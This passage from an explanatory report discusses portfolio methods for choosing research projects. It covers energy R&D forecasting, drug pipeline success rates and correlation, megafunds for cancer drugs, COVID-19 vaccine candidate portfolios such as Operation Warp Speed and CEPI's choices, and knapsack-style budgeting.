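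A government that cares about its citizens' incomes has little reason to worry about the spread of the $29 billion gain in 2030, which is only about 0.2 percent of the American economy's output in 2010. It has more reason to worry about missing a goal that others depend on, or about a disaster that would make everyone poorer. The Department of Energy commissioned the Stochastic Energy Deployment System, which estimates each research portfolio's range of benefits and costs and its probability of meeting national technology goals. The system takes experts' probability distributions for the cost and performance of technologies and simulates their effects many times in a model of energy and the economy. According to *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty* (Milford, Henrion and colleagues, 2021), the department used to consider research activities in isolation in its detailed analyses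 and give little attention to uncertainty.

### What the energy models can't yet do

Several people who build such models reviewed their limits in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025). They include Erin Baker of the 2011 study, and Max Henrion and Samuel Baldwin, who worked on the Stochastic Energy Deployment System. The group hopes that technology forecasts can eventually help governments as weather forecasts do, for instance in deciding how widely to diversify. It does not expect precise predictions, and considers a model useful if it leads to better decisions than less careful planning would.

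The main concern is validating the forecasting models. A forecaster can test a model by fitting it to older data and checking its predictions against newer data. This works for simple rules such as Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production. It is much harder for a model with many technologies and interactions, because there may not be enough data to test them all. In early comparisons, forecasts based on data did better than those based on experts' judgments. Past forecasts have been too pessimistic about renewable energy and too optimistic about nuclear power.

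Better cost forecasts would solve only part of the problem of setting a research budget. Solar panels may become cheaper than an expert predicted, but this doesn't show that more public research would have made them cheaper still. Chan and Anadon's estimate of the return on an extra dollar depends on the difference between costs at two levels of funding, and only one of those levels ever occurs. The experts' estimates of that difference are therefore harder to check than their cost estimates.

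Trancik and colleagues recommend simpler models, which are easier to test, run faster and let officials try out their own assumptions. They acknowledge that a simpler model may leave out important interactions. For example, a model of vehicles alone might be testable but would miss the link between car batteries and grid storage. They also suggest methods that don't pick a single best portfolio, such as discarding a portfolio only if another beats it under every plausible set of probabilities.

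When nobody can give reliable probabilities, Trancik and colleagues say it is often appropriate to diversify fully across all available energy technologies until more information arrives. This is close to Andrew Stirling's case for diversity in electricity supply and, like his index, depends on the choice of categories. A government that counts solar panels as one technology and one that counts three kinds of solar cell could both claim to diversify fully yet spend very different shares of their budgets on solar research.

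## Drug development pipelines as portfolios

Drug companies know much more than government energy planners about how often research succeeds. Analysts can estimate a new drug's chance of success from commercial databases, which record thousands of regulators' decisions to approve or reject drugs. They have much more difficulty estimating how often drugs fail together.

### The phases of a pipeline

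A drug starts in the preclinical stage, when researchers test it in the laboratory and on animals. In phase 1 they give it to a small group of people to check its safety and find a dose. In phase 2 they test whether it works in patients, and in phase 3 they try to confirm the result in a much larger group. The company then applies to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, for approval.

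Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) covers 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, estimated success rates from two other Citeline databases. The table also gives the average costs that Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012), in *Commercializing biomedical research through securitization techniques*, assumed for cancer drugs.

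| Stage | Average cost per drug (millions of dollars) | Pass rate, Citeline | Pass rate, Conter and Ion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 6 | not covered | 40% |
| Phase 1 | 19 | 47.3% | 70% |
| Phase 2 | 50 | 28.0% | 46.8% |
| Phase 3 | 188 | 55.0% | 63% (including approval) |
| Application | not given | 91.8% | included in phase 3 |
| Phase 1 to approval | | 6.7% | 20.8% |

The two estimates of the overall success rate differ by a factor of three. Conter and Ion use a longer period and count a programme as successful if the drug won approval for that disease in the United States, Japan or the European Union. The rate also depends on what is counted. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) counted active ingredients instead of pairs of drug and disease, and found 274 approvals for 2,092 ingredients at 18 large companies, or about 13 percent. An ingredient that fails against four diseases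 and works against a fifth is one success out of one in their count and one out of five in Citeline's. Citeline's magazine In Vivo reports that the rate fell from 7.9 to 6.7 percent over three years.

A company can stop paying for a drug as soon as it fails, which saves a great deal of money. With the costs in the table and Citeline's rates, a drug entering phase 1 has an expected cost of 19 + 0.473 × 50 + 0.473 × 0.28 × 188 = $68 million, or about $1 billion per approval. If the company had to pay for all three phases at the start, each drug would cost $257 million and each approval $3.8 billion. Markowitz's formula assumes that an investor chooses a portfolio once, so it leaves out the value of being able to stop.

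### Mean, variance and covariance of yes-or-no projects

A yes-or-no project yields V with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its two statistics are

mean = pV

variance = p(1 − p)V²

The covariance of two such projects depends on the probability that both succeed, p₁₂:

covariance = V₁V₂(p₁₂ − p₁p₂)

If both projects have the same chance p of success, their correlation is (p₁₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where p₁₂ is the chance that both succeed. Even a small correlation matters a lot when p is low. Two independent drugs with a 5 percent chance each have a 0.25 percent chance of both succeeding. At a correlation of 0.1, that chance is 0.725 percent, so the success of one drug raises the other's chance from 5 percent to 14.5 percent.

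Drugs with a low chance of success also make poor hedges for one another. The probability that both succeed can't be less than zero, so if each has a 5 percent chance, the correlation between their outcomes can't be lower than about −0.05. A planner can reduce risk by choosing drugs that fail for unrelated reasons, but can't find one that reliably succeeds when another fails.

### A free project that the formula rejects

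Suppose a company can take on a project that costs nothing and has a 10 percent chance of yielding 100. Its mean is 10 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100² = 900. With a risk aversion λ of 0.04, its mean-variance score is 10 − 0.02 × 900 = −8. Under this objective, the company should refuse the project, although it can't lose money on it. If the company could take a fraction of the project, it would maximize its score by taking 28 percent and giving up the rest.

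Variance grows with the square of the prize, so a large prize counts against the project, as it did for the space agency's propulsion programme. Ringuest and colleagues avoid this by replacing variance with the Gini measure, which Haim Shalit and Shlomo Yitzhaki had applied to financial portfolios in 1984. The Gini measure is half the average difference between the payoffs of two independent attempts at the same project. For the free project, the payoffs differ only if one attempt succeeds and the other fails, and the difference is then 100. The probability of this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the Gini measure is ½ × 0.18 × 100 = 9.

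Subtracting the Gini measure from the mean gives the project a score of 10 − 9 = 1. In general, this score is the expected result of the worse of two attempts. Here, both attempts succeed 1 percent of the time, and the worse one then yields 100. A project that can't lose money can't have a negative score, and a larger prize always raises the score. For a yes-or-no project with no cost, the score is p²V.

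Under the mean-Gini rule, a planner rejects portfolio B if some portfolio A has at least as high a mean and at least as high a mean minus Gini, and is strictly higher on one of the two. If every risk-averse decision maker would prefer A to B, a relation economists call stochastic dominance, the rule always eliminates B. The rule can leave more than one portfolio. For example, a certain payment of 2 has a lower mean than the free project but a higher mean minus Gini (2 instead of 1), so the rule keeps both and the manager has to choose.

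Ringuest and colleagues tested the rule on five invented projects and then on 30 real candidates from an anonymous company. Thirty projects can form more than a billion portfolios, so a simple rule is a practical way to narrow them down. However, the Gini measure of a portfolio depends on which projects succeed together. In *Using mean-Gini and stochastic dominance to choose project portfolios with parameter uncertainty*, Marcondes, Leme and colleagues (2017) add that such methods ignore uncertainty about the projects' parameters. A planner who believes that a drug has a 10 percent chance of success when it really has 5 percent will overstate its score fourfold, because the score depends on the square of that chance.

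### Models of whole pipelines

A drug company also has to decide in which order to develop its candidates, since they compete for the same laboratories, staff and money. *A Genetic Algorithm-Based Pharmaceutical Portfolio Selection and Scheduling Framework*, by Blau, Rajan and colleagues at Purdue University with a co-author from Eli Lilly, treats development times, costs, resource needs and future sales as uncertain. Ten candidates can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and the outcome of each order depends on chance, so a planner can't simply compare them all.

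A genetic algorithm searches for a good plan by scoring a set of possible plans, combining parts of the best ones into new plans, and repeating the process. *Development of computational models for strategic and tactical management of pharmaceutical R&D*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, combines this search with a simulation of the pipeline to raise returns while reducing risk and time to market. The thesis criticizes the charts managers usually use to compare reward and risk, because they can't resolve the trade-off between the two. An optimizer can resolve it, but only if managers supply a probability distribution for every uncertain quantity, and the quality of the resulting plan depends on how accurate those distributions are.

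Drugs in one pipeline also affect each other's value. Min Ding and Jehoshua Eliashberg, in *Structuring the NP Pipeline*, ask how many candidates a company should run at each phase when they all compete for a single market, as prototype AIDS vaccines do. Companies and governments faced the same question with COVID-19 vaccines. *Valuing R&D Projects in a Portfolio* studies these interactions by measuring how a firm's market value changes when one of its phase 3 trials fails. A drug's value depends on which of the firm's other projects address the same need or use the same resources, so a model that assigns each drug a fixed value can misjudge the cost of a failure.

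Conter and Ion tested diversification on real outcomes. They drew between 1 and 100 past drug programmes at random and divided the number of approvals by trial costs sampled from estimated distributions. Portfolios of 20 drugs had a standard deviation 70 percent lower than single drugs, and the chance of no approval fell from 79 percent to less than 1 percent. The average return rose from 0.57 to 1.05 approvals per billion dollars, and hardly improved beyond 20 drugs.

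The reduction in risk is real, but the higher average return comes mostly from the way it is calculated. Suppose one drug fails after costing $0.1 billion and another wins approval after costing $0.4 billion. Held separately, they return 0 and 2.5 approvals per billion, an average of 1.25. Held together, they return 2 per billion, although the total spending and the number of approvals are the same. Successful drugs go through every phase and cost more than most failures, so averaging the separate ratios understates the group's return. On this evidence, merging small firms into large ones would not double approvals per dollar.

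### A very large fund for cancer drugs

A company with a single early-stage drug can hardly borrow, because it will probably have no money to repay the loan. Fernandez, Stein and Lo proposed a "megafund" that would own enough drugs to sell bonds. Bond investors have far more money than the venture capitalists who usually finance such companies. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Megafunds* (Fernandez, Lo and Stein, 2015), venture capital firms had $157 billion to invest in 2014, while the American bond market was worth $39 trillion.

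"Commercializing biomedical research through securitization techniques" (Fernandez, Stein and Lo, 2012) gives an example in which a drug costs $200 million to develop over ten years and has a 5 percent chance of success. A successful drug is worth $12.3 billion in year ten, so the expected return is 11.9 percent a year, but an investor in one drug has a 95 percent chance of losing everything. A fund that spends $30 billion on 150 independent drugs can expect 7.5 successes. It could promise bondholders $24.6 billion in year ten, the value of two successes, with a 0.4 percent chance of failing to pay in full. At an interest rate of 3.85 percent, these bonds would raise $16.8 billion, and shareholders would provide the rest.

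Fernandez and colleagues' main simulation is more detailed. It models a fund that buys cancer drugs, pays for their trials and sells them to other companies as they advance. The fund repays senior bondholders first, then junior bondholders, and shareholders keep what is left. The researchers used data on 733 compounds that entered trials between 1990 and 2011 to estimate how often cancer drugs move from one phase to the next. The table shows the results of 500,000 simulated runs for each of two funds.

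| | Early-stage fund | Later-stage fund |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs bought | 100 preclinical, 100 in phase 1 | 100 in phase 2 |
| Senior bonds, paying 5% | $1.25 billion | $6 billion |
| Junior bonds, paying 8% | $1.25 billion | $3 billion |
| Shares | $2.5 billion | $6 billion |
| Shareholders' average annual return | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| Same, for a smaller fund without bonds | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Chance that shareholders lose money | 20% | 10% |
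| Chance of default on senior bonds | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Chance of default on junior bonds | 0.87% | 0.60% |

These returns are too low for most venture capitalists but might satisfy pension funds, which typically targeted about 8 percent at the time. The drug fund chooses its investments only by their phase, so the results do not depend on a manager's skill.

The simulation's results depend on optimistic success rates. Its phase-to-phase rates imply that about 20 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 eventually win approval, yet Fernandez and colleagues themselves quote an approval rate of 6.7 percent for cancer drugs, and Conter and Ion find 8.4 percent. When Lo and Siah (2021), in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, cut the chance of success at each phase by a tenth in a simulation of a smaller fund, the shareholders' return fell from 11.0 to 6.7 percent.

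The fund also depends on finding buyers, because it repays its bonds mostly by selling drugs that are still in development. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the market for these drugs may be too small, but they expect it to grow if megafunds bring in tens of billions of dollars. A fund of this size may also struggle to find enough good projects. They cite a study in which returns were highest for venture capital funds of $100 to $250 million and declined above $500 million, but they argue that a megafund can accept lower returns because it carries less risk.

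### Why correlation decides the result

The earlier formula for money split evenly among n investments also gives the variance of a fund's success rate, with σ² = p(1 − p). For 150 independent projects with a 5 percent chance of success each, the standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points, so the fund can be fairly sure of several successes. At a correlation of 0.1, it is 7.1 points, more than the average success rate. Adding more drugs at that correlation hardly reduces the standard deviation. A fund with 1,500 drugs would cost $300 billion in the simple example and still have a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

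The bonds that looked almost perfectly safe become very risky, because the chance of fewer than two successes rises from 0.4 percent to about a third. The exact figure depends on how the drugs' outcomes are linked as well as on the correlation. It is about 32 percent if a hidden, normally distributed factor raises or lowers every drug's chance of success, and about 38 percent if the fund's underlying success rate is random and follows a beta distribution. The expected number of successes is still 7.5, but some runs have many and others have none.

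Fernandez and colleagues knew that independence was unrealistic and used a correlation of 0.2 in their main simulation, but only between the prices of the drugs. Each drug still passed or failed its trials independently of the others. Lo and Siah instead linked the drugs' success in trials through one common factor. They simulated a $575 million fund that buys 23 preclinical drugs for rare diseases and sells them after phase 2 at the latest.

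| Correlation between drugs' success in trials | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' average annual return | 11.9% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Chance that shareholders lose money | 10.9% | 19.3% | 24.4% |
| Chance that they earn more than 25% a year | 6.7% | 14.5% | 20.2% |
| Chance of default on junior bonds | 0.20% | 0.54% | 0.87% |

Correlation makes very good and very bad results more common. The very good results give shareholders some compensation for the very bad ones, but bondholders get none because they never receive more than the promised interest. The senior bonds almost never default, even at a correlation of 0.4. This fund is much safer than the one in the simple example because its drugs have a 29 percent chance of completing phase 2, it can sell drugs early when cash runs short, and those that reach phase 2 are already worth something to a buyer. Its safety therefore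 depends on buyers continuing to pay for unfinished drugs after many similar ones have failed.

The correct correlation between drug projects is unknown. Lo and Siah found no historical estimate in the literature, so they chose 0.2 by judgment, arguing that many rare diseases have unrelated genetic causes.

Drugs that act on the same molecule in the body, called their target, have correlated outcomes because they will all fail if that target has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose a target has a 25 percent chance of being the right one, and each drug has a 20 percent chance of working if it is. Each drug then has a 5 percent chance overall, and two drugs with the same target have a correlation of 0.16. If 150 drugs have 150 different targets, the standard deviation of the success rate is 1.8 points, as before. With ten targets and 15 drugs for each, it is 3.2 points. If all 150 have the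 same target, it is 8.8 points, and the chance that none succeeds is at least 75 percent.

Real drugs are clustered in this way. Conter and Ion count 47,546 drugs for only 3,464 targets, an average of 13.7 each, and the clustering has increased since 1998. They also find that a drug is more likely to win approval if others with the same target have done so. When they built portfolios by picking targets at random and including every drug for each one, the ratio of return to risk was lower in every year than when they picked drugs at random. But the number of targets has also grown, and they conclude that the average correlation between two randomly chosen drugs has fallen. A fund manager can therefore still diversify widely by considering the drugs' targets as well as the number of drugs.

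### What was tried later

Andrew Lo did not plan to launch a megafund himself and said his expertise lay outside drug investment. The closest existing business was Royalty Pharma, which had about $8 billion in assets, partly financed with bonds. It buys royalties on approved drugs and those in late trials, so it avoids the early research that Lo and his colleagues designed their fund to finance. Researchers also simulated narrower funds. *A Portfolio Approach to Accelerate Therapeutic Innovation in Ovarian Cancer* (Chaudhuri, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) models a hypothetical portfolio of 25 early-stage projects, all aimed at that one disease. A single-disease fund is easier to explain to donors and patients, but its projects are more likely to fail for the same reason.

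*Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation* (2024) presents the American company BridgeBio as applying portfolio theory to rare diseases. According to a 2026 essay on the biotechnology blog Owl Posting, Centessa Pharmaceuticals is a better test. The investment firm Medicxi founded Centessa in late 2020 by combining ten private companies with one drug each, for conditions as different as haemophilia, narcolepsy and cancer. Its shares began trading in May 2021 at $20. The essay concludes that the model did not work.

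Ten drugs are far fewer than the 100 or 200 in the simulated funds, and Centessa went public by selling shares, so its experience is weak evidence on whether research bonds could work. Drugs for different diseases also may not succeed or fail independently. Conter and Ion find that companies are more likely to stop trials for lack of money when the stock market is pessimistic or volatile and few firms are going public. Such terminations rose from 2.2 percent of all terminated trials in 2000 to 7.8 percent in 2023. A fund with long-term bonds would be less exposed to this while its drugs were in trials. But it would still have to sell drugs to repay the bonds, and buyers may offer less for all of them in the same bad years.

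## COVID-19 vaccine candidates and the chance that at least one works

A fund that owns cancer drugs earns more with every drug that succeeds, whereas a government trying to end a pandemic needs one good vaccine and enough doses of it. A second working vaccine gives the government some insurance and extra supply, but much less benefit than the first. The premise that returns add up is therefore a poor guide to choosing vaccines.

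### When one success is enough

If a single success brings the whole benefit, a portfolio is worth that benefit times the probability that at least one project succeeds. For two projects with chances p₁ and p₂, that probability is

P(at least one success) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂

where p₁₂ is the chance that both succeed. A higher covariance between the two raises p₁₂ and so lowers the value of the pair, as it did for research on better engines and electric cars.

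Vaccine developers usually build on a platform, a general method of making vaccines that they can adapt to different viruses. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, for example, give the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. If a platform doesn't work against a new virus, every candidate built on it fails.

Suppose a government funds ten candidates, each with a 20 percent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Now suppose each platform works independently with probability 0.4, and a candidate on a working platform succeeds with probability 0.5, so each candidate still has a 20 percent chance. Ten candidates on one platform have a 0.4 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) chance of at least one success, or 40 percent. Two candidates on the same platform have a 30 percent chance, so two on each of five platforms have a chance of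 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.

| Ten candidates | Expected successes | Variance of the number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 1.6 | 89% |
| Two on each of five platforms | 2 | 2.2 | 83% |
| All on one platform | 2 | 7.0 | 40% |

A funder who considers only the expected number of successful vaccines would rate these portfolios equally. Ranking them by variance gives the right order, even though the only bad outcome is that no vaccine works.

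The first candidate on a platform has a 20 percent chance of success. A second on the same platform adds 10 percentage points to the chance that at least one works, and a third adds 5. A candidate on a new platform adds 80 percent of its own chance of success, because the first candidate fails 80 percent of the time. The new platform is therefore the better second choice if its candidate has more than a 12.5 percent chance of success.

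### How many vaccines to fund in 2020

Firms usually build factories for a vaccine only after it has passed its trials. Early in the pandemic, a group of economists called Accelerating Health Technologies advised governments to pay for factories while the trials were still running. A successful vaccine would then be available months earlier, but the government would lose the money spent on factories for vaccines that failed. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) describe the group's model, in which a vaccine succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels. The model's probabilities date from August 2020 and are based on historical data and conversations with experts.

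| Level | Who fails if there is a problem | Chance of no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Every vaccine | 0.9 |
| Platform | Every candidate on the platform | 0.8 for viral vector, inactivated, attenuated and protein vaccines; 0.6 for RNA; 0.4 for DNA |
| Subcategory | Every candidate using that version of the platform | 0.8 |
| Candidate | That candidate only | 0.5 in phase 3; 0.32 in phase 2; 0.23 in phase 1; 0.14 before trials |

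Multiplying the four probabilities gives each candidate's chance of success. An mRNA vaccine in phase 3 has a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 22 percent, and the best candidates have 29 percent. The levels also determine the correlations between candidates. Two phase 3 mRNA vaccines of the same subcategory have a correlation of 0.36. The correlation is only 0.04 between an mRNA vaccine and a viral vector vaccine, which uses a harmless virus as a carrier. No portfolio can have more than a 90 percent chance of a success, because there is a 10 percent chance that no vaccine works.

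Ahuja and colleagues let a government buy a different amount of production capacity for each candidate, and added up the capacity of those that succeeded instead of assuming that one success was enough. Each additional unit of capacity is worth less than the one before. Doubling capacity halves the time needed to vaccinate everyone, and doubling it again saves only half as much time. The first doses also prevent the most deaths, because governments give them to the people at greatest risk.

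The table shows the optimal portfolio for the United States under different assumptions. In the base case, capacity to make one course of vaccine per year costs $10, and early investment speeds up delivery by three months.

| Assumption | Candidates | Capacity bought (millions of courses a month) | Expected benefit per person | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 27 | 462 | $923 | $170 |
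| Half the optimal budget | 18 | 231 | $775 | $85 |
| Delivery six months sooner | 30 | 476 | $1,407 | $175 |
| Candidate-level failures half as likely | 25 | 337 | $1,016 | $124 |
| Capacity costs $20 | 18 | 304 | $841 | $223 |
| Capacity costs $40 | 12 | 187 | $720 | $275 |

In the base case, the government would spend about $55 billion and expect only about a fifth of the capacity to be usable. The first half of the budget brings most of the benefit. The second half adds $148 of benefit per person at a cost of $85, which is still worthwhile but by a much smaller margin. Poorer countries lose less output to the pandemic in dollars, so their best portfolios are smaller. Chile's has 12 candidates, while those of low-income countries average 1.3.

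The optimal number of candidates depends more on the price of capacity than on the candidates' chances of success. The base case treats the price as fixed, which is reasonable for one small country. But if all countries followed the advice, they would bid against one another for the same factories and materials. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that the price would then be around $10, $20 or $40, depending on how readily suppliers could expand.

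They also tested a higher correlation by doubling the chance of failure at the subcategory level and halving it at the candidate level. They say this keeps each candidate's overall chance of success constant, but a phase 1 candidate's chance of passing both levels rises from 18 to 37 percent. The optimal American portfolio grows to 30 candidates and its expected benefit rises, but the test can't separate the effect of correlation from that of the higher chance of success.

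### Five candidates or fifteen

In *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics*, Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) present a simpler version that maximizes the chance that at least one vaccine succeeds. The government pays for enough capacity for each chosen vaccine to cover the country in three months, so a second success adds nothing. They build the portfolio one candidate at a time, always adding the one that most increases that chance. This method can miss the best combination, but they checked every portfolio of up to seven vaccines and found none better.

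The method selected an mRNA vaccine over a second inactivated-virus vaccine, even though the mRNA platform was more likely to fail, because the portfolio already had an inactivated-virus vaccine. Picking the candidates with the highest individual chances did almost as well, with a chance of at least one success that was at most about two percentage points lower. Athey and colleagues value an early success at $1.6 trillion, so two points would be worth $32 billion.

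The expected cost is $53 billion for five candidates and $177 billion for fifteen. The fifteenth has only a 9 percent chance of success, so its maker needs a high price per dose to take part, and the government has to offer the same price to every firm. The ten extra candidates raise the chance of at least one success by 15 percentage points, so they are worth the additional $124 billion if an early success is worth more than about $825 billion.

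At a value of $1.6 trillion, fifteen candidates are clearly better than five. But Ahuja and colleagues valued a similar amount of early capacity at $557 billion for the United States, which would make the ten extra candidates worth only $84 billion. The $557 billion figure assumes that treatments and other measures would halve the harm from the pandemic before vaccines arrived, an assumption they later called too optimistic. Without it, the value is about $1.1 trillion and fifteen candidates are again better than five. The case for fifteen candidates depends on a forecast of the pandemic as well as on the vaccines' chances.

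### CEPI's choice of platforms before the pandemic

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, faced a smaller version of this problem in 2018. It had about $140 million for platforms that could quickly produce a vaccine against an unknown virus. It was reviewing 16 projects, which used five types of platform and would have cost $390 million in total. Gouglas and Marsh (2021) describe their analysis to help CEPI choose in *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*.

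Reviewers judged each project on seven factors, including safety, speed of manufacture and the applicant's competence. Gouglas and Marsh multiplied the probabilities for the seven factors to get the project's chance of success. For each of the five types of platform, they then calculated the chance that at least one project would succeed, weighted it by how much experts valued that type, and added up the results. The weights came from a survey in which 48 experts chose between hypothetical portfolios. They valued raising the chance of an RNA success from 0 to 30 percent almost four times as much as raising it from 30 to 60 percent.

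A portfolio's value is therefore summed across platforms, but not across projects on the same platform. This makes sense for CEPI, which was preparing for many possible viruses that might need different platforms. However, Gouglas and Marsh calculated the chance of at least one success on a platform as if its projects were independent. In the earlier example, their formula would put that chance at 89 percent for ten candidates on one platform, instead of 40 percent. Their model favours spreading projects across platforms only because the experts said they preferred to do so.

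The model's best portfolio contained two RNA, two viral vector and two protein projects, which CEPI's scientific advisers also recommended. It had only a 54 percent chance of being better than the runner-up. CEPI's board then dropped one viral vector and one protein project after further checks. Gouglas and Marsh also applied mean-variance and mean-Gini tests. Portfolios with higher expected value had higher variance, and no other portfolio within the budget matched the best one's expected value. But Gouglas and Marsh had no data on how much risk the board would accept, so they couldn't say whether its caution was justified.

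### Operation Warp Speed's six candidates

The United States launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to develop and manufacture vaccines. Its chief operating officer, General Gustave Perna, told the Senate that the programme aimed to fund two candidates on each of four platforms, in case of problems with safety, efficacy, manufacturing or timing (Perna, 2021). Funding two candidates on a platform protects against a mistake by one company, and funding several platforms protects against a flaw in one platform's method.

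The programme ended up with six candidates on three platforms and none on the fourth, which used weakened viruses that can still multiply. Five of the six had entered phase 3 by the end of January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The table also gives their status in July 2022, when Athey and colleagues counted the authorizations.

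| Candidate | Platform | January 2021 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Authorized in the US, about 95% efficacy | Authorized in the US |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorized in the US, about 95% efficacy | Authorized in the US |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | Phase 3 | Authorized in the US |
| Oxford and AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Phase 3 | Authorized in the EU, not in the US |
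| Novavax | Protein | Phase 3 | Authorized in the US |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Not yet in phase 3 | Not authorized |

Athey and colleagues put the programme's spending at $18 billion, about a third of the $55 billion that the group's model recommended. They say that even half the recommended budget would have more than doubled this spending, but $27.5 billion is only about one and a half times $18 billion. Alex Tabarrok, a member of the group, recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that governments everywhere reacted to the group's advice with "sticker shock".

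### How the outcomes compare with the probabilities

Five of the six vaccines (83 percent) won authorization, whereas the model's highest probability for any single vaccine was 29 percent. Even if all six had already been in phase 3 in August 2020, and each pair on the same platform had shared a subcategory, the model would have predicted an average of 1.6 successes, with five or more only about 2 percent of the time.

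This comparison understates the model's accuracy. Ahuja and colleagues counted a vaccine as successful only if its maker could also produce it in large quantities quickly, which authorization doesn't guarantee. Pfizer delivered only half the 40 million doses it had projected for 2020. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had together released 64 million of the 200 million doses they owed the government by the end of March. Counting only vaccines in use in the United States by the end of January gives two successes, close to the predicted average. Warp Speed's managers also chose their candidates carefully and may have known more than the economists did.

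Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their probabilities had been somewhat too low. They had expected several clear failures among heavily funded vaccines but by January 2021 had seen only one, from the University of Queensland. People who received it could falsely test positive for HIV, because the "molecular clamp" that held its protein in shape included a fragment of an HIV protein. One of the four projects that CEPI's board had approved in 2018 used this type of technology. Any vaccine made with the same clamp would have had the same defect, and reviewers could easily have missed this shared cause of failure.

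Athey and colleagues add that their recommended portfolios would have been too large if they had underestimated either the chances of success or the correlations, though underestimating the correlations doesn't always have this effect. If candidates on the same platform are more correlated than expected, another candidate on that platform is worth less, but one on a different platform may be worth more. A higher chance that no vaccine can work against the virus lowers the value of every candidate.

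The group also estimated that with its recommended capacity, the United States would have finished vaccinating 70 percent of its people in March 2021 instead of July, a gain of $167 billion. The world would have finished in October 2021 instead of June 2022, a gain of $1.14 trillion. These gains come from building more factories for the vaccines that worked and don't depend on funding more candidates. The U.S. estimate includes AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the United States never authorized.

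One pandemic provides little evidence about the probabilities at the upper levels of the model, because the virus and each platform were tested only once. The chance that both mRNA vaccines would succeed is only a third higher if the platform's chance of working was 0.8 than if it was 0.6, so their success can't settle which figure was right. It shows that mRNA vaccines can work against a coronavirus, but is much weaker evidence about a virus as difficult as HIV.

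The outcome also can't show that diversification was necessary, since a government that had funded only the two mRNA vaccines would have done very well. But nobody knew this in advance. The model gave mRNA a lower chance of success than the other two platforms, so a government that had backed only the platforms with the best odds would have missed the two vaccines that the United States authorized first.

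### Later use of the platform approach

Ahuja and colleagues published their code so that governments could update the probabilities and use it in a future pandemic. Athey and colleagues reused the model in 2022 to argue that governments should invest in capacity before the next one. Expanding the supply of materials and factories in advance would keep prices lower in an emergency, so governments could afford a larger portfolio.

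CEPI has continued to spread its money over platforms. CEPI (2021) reports that it had supported 11 rapid-response platforms, and on its platform technologies page it promises to bring at least three more into clinical trials over five years. Under its current strategy, CEPI (2026) aims to give the world a head start on about three quarters of the virus families considered high-risk.

Successes against different diseases roughly add up, so preparing for many viruses is closer to Markowitz's problem than stopping one pandemic is. A platform that works can be used again for the next virus, so CEPI has a reason to keep funding successful platforms as well as adding new ones. Gouglas and Marsh point out that mean-variance analysis ignores this kind of learning, and recommend that funders revise their portfolios as evidence on each platform accumulates.

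## Projects that cannot be split and that depend on one another

CEPI could accept or reject each of the 16 platform projects it was reviewing, but it couldn't fund only part of one. Some projects are also useless without another, and some repeat another's work. Since the 1960s, operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning problems, have studied how to choose among projects that can't be split or that depend on one another.

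### Accepting or rejecting whole projects

Write vᵢ for the value of project i, cᵢ for its cost and M for the budget. Let xᵢ be 1 if the funder accepts the project and 0 if not. The problem is then

maximize Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ M, with every xᵢ equal to 0 or 1

Choosing among projects that cannot be split is an integer program. Operations researchers call it the knapsack problem, because a hiker choosing what to pack under a weight limit faces the same task.

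Suppose project A costs 6 and is worth 13, B costs 5 and is worth 10, and C costs 5 and is worth 9.5. A funder who ranks them by value per unit of cost puts A first (2.17), then B (2.0) and C (1.9). With a budget of 10, this funder accepts A and has 4 left over, which is too little for either B or C. Together, B and C would have used the whole budget and been worth 19.5, which is 50% more than A.

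| Budget | Choice by ranking | Value | Best set of whole projects | Value | Value if projects could be split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | 13 | A | 13 | 19 |
| 10 | A | 13 | B and C | 19.5 | 21 |
| 11 | A and B | 23 | A and B | 23 | 23 |
| 15 | A and B | 23 | A and B | 23 | 30.6 |
| 16 | All three | 32.5 | All three | 32.5 | 32.5 |

Raising the budget from 10 to 11 increases the best value by 3.5 and removes C from the best set. The next four units of money add no value. A funder with a budget of 10 should therefore try hard to find one more unit.

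In the example, ranking gives the wrong answer only for budgets from 10 to just under 11. In general, ranking loses less than the value of the highest-ranked project that doesn't fit. A funder with 200 small grants of similar value loses at most about half a percent by ranking, while one choosing among a few large projects can lose a third, as in the example.

### Weingartner's budgets over several years

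Most projects need money for more than one year, and each year has its own budget. H. Martin Weingartner studied this problem for companies planning investments. Weingartner and Ness (1966), in *Methods for the Solution of the Multi-Dimensional 0/1 Knapsack Problem*, gave each year a separate spending limit. Suppose A costs 3 in each of two years, while B and C each cost 3 in the first year and 2 in the second. A funder with 5 a year has the same total of 10 as before, but can't start B and C together because they need 6 in the first year. The best choice is now A alone.

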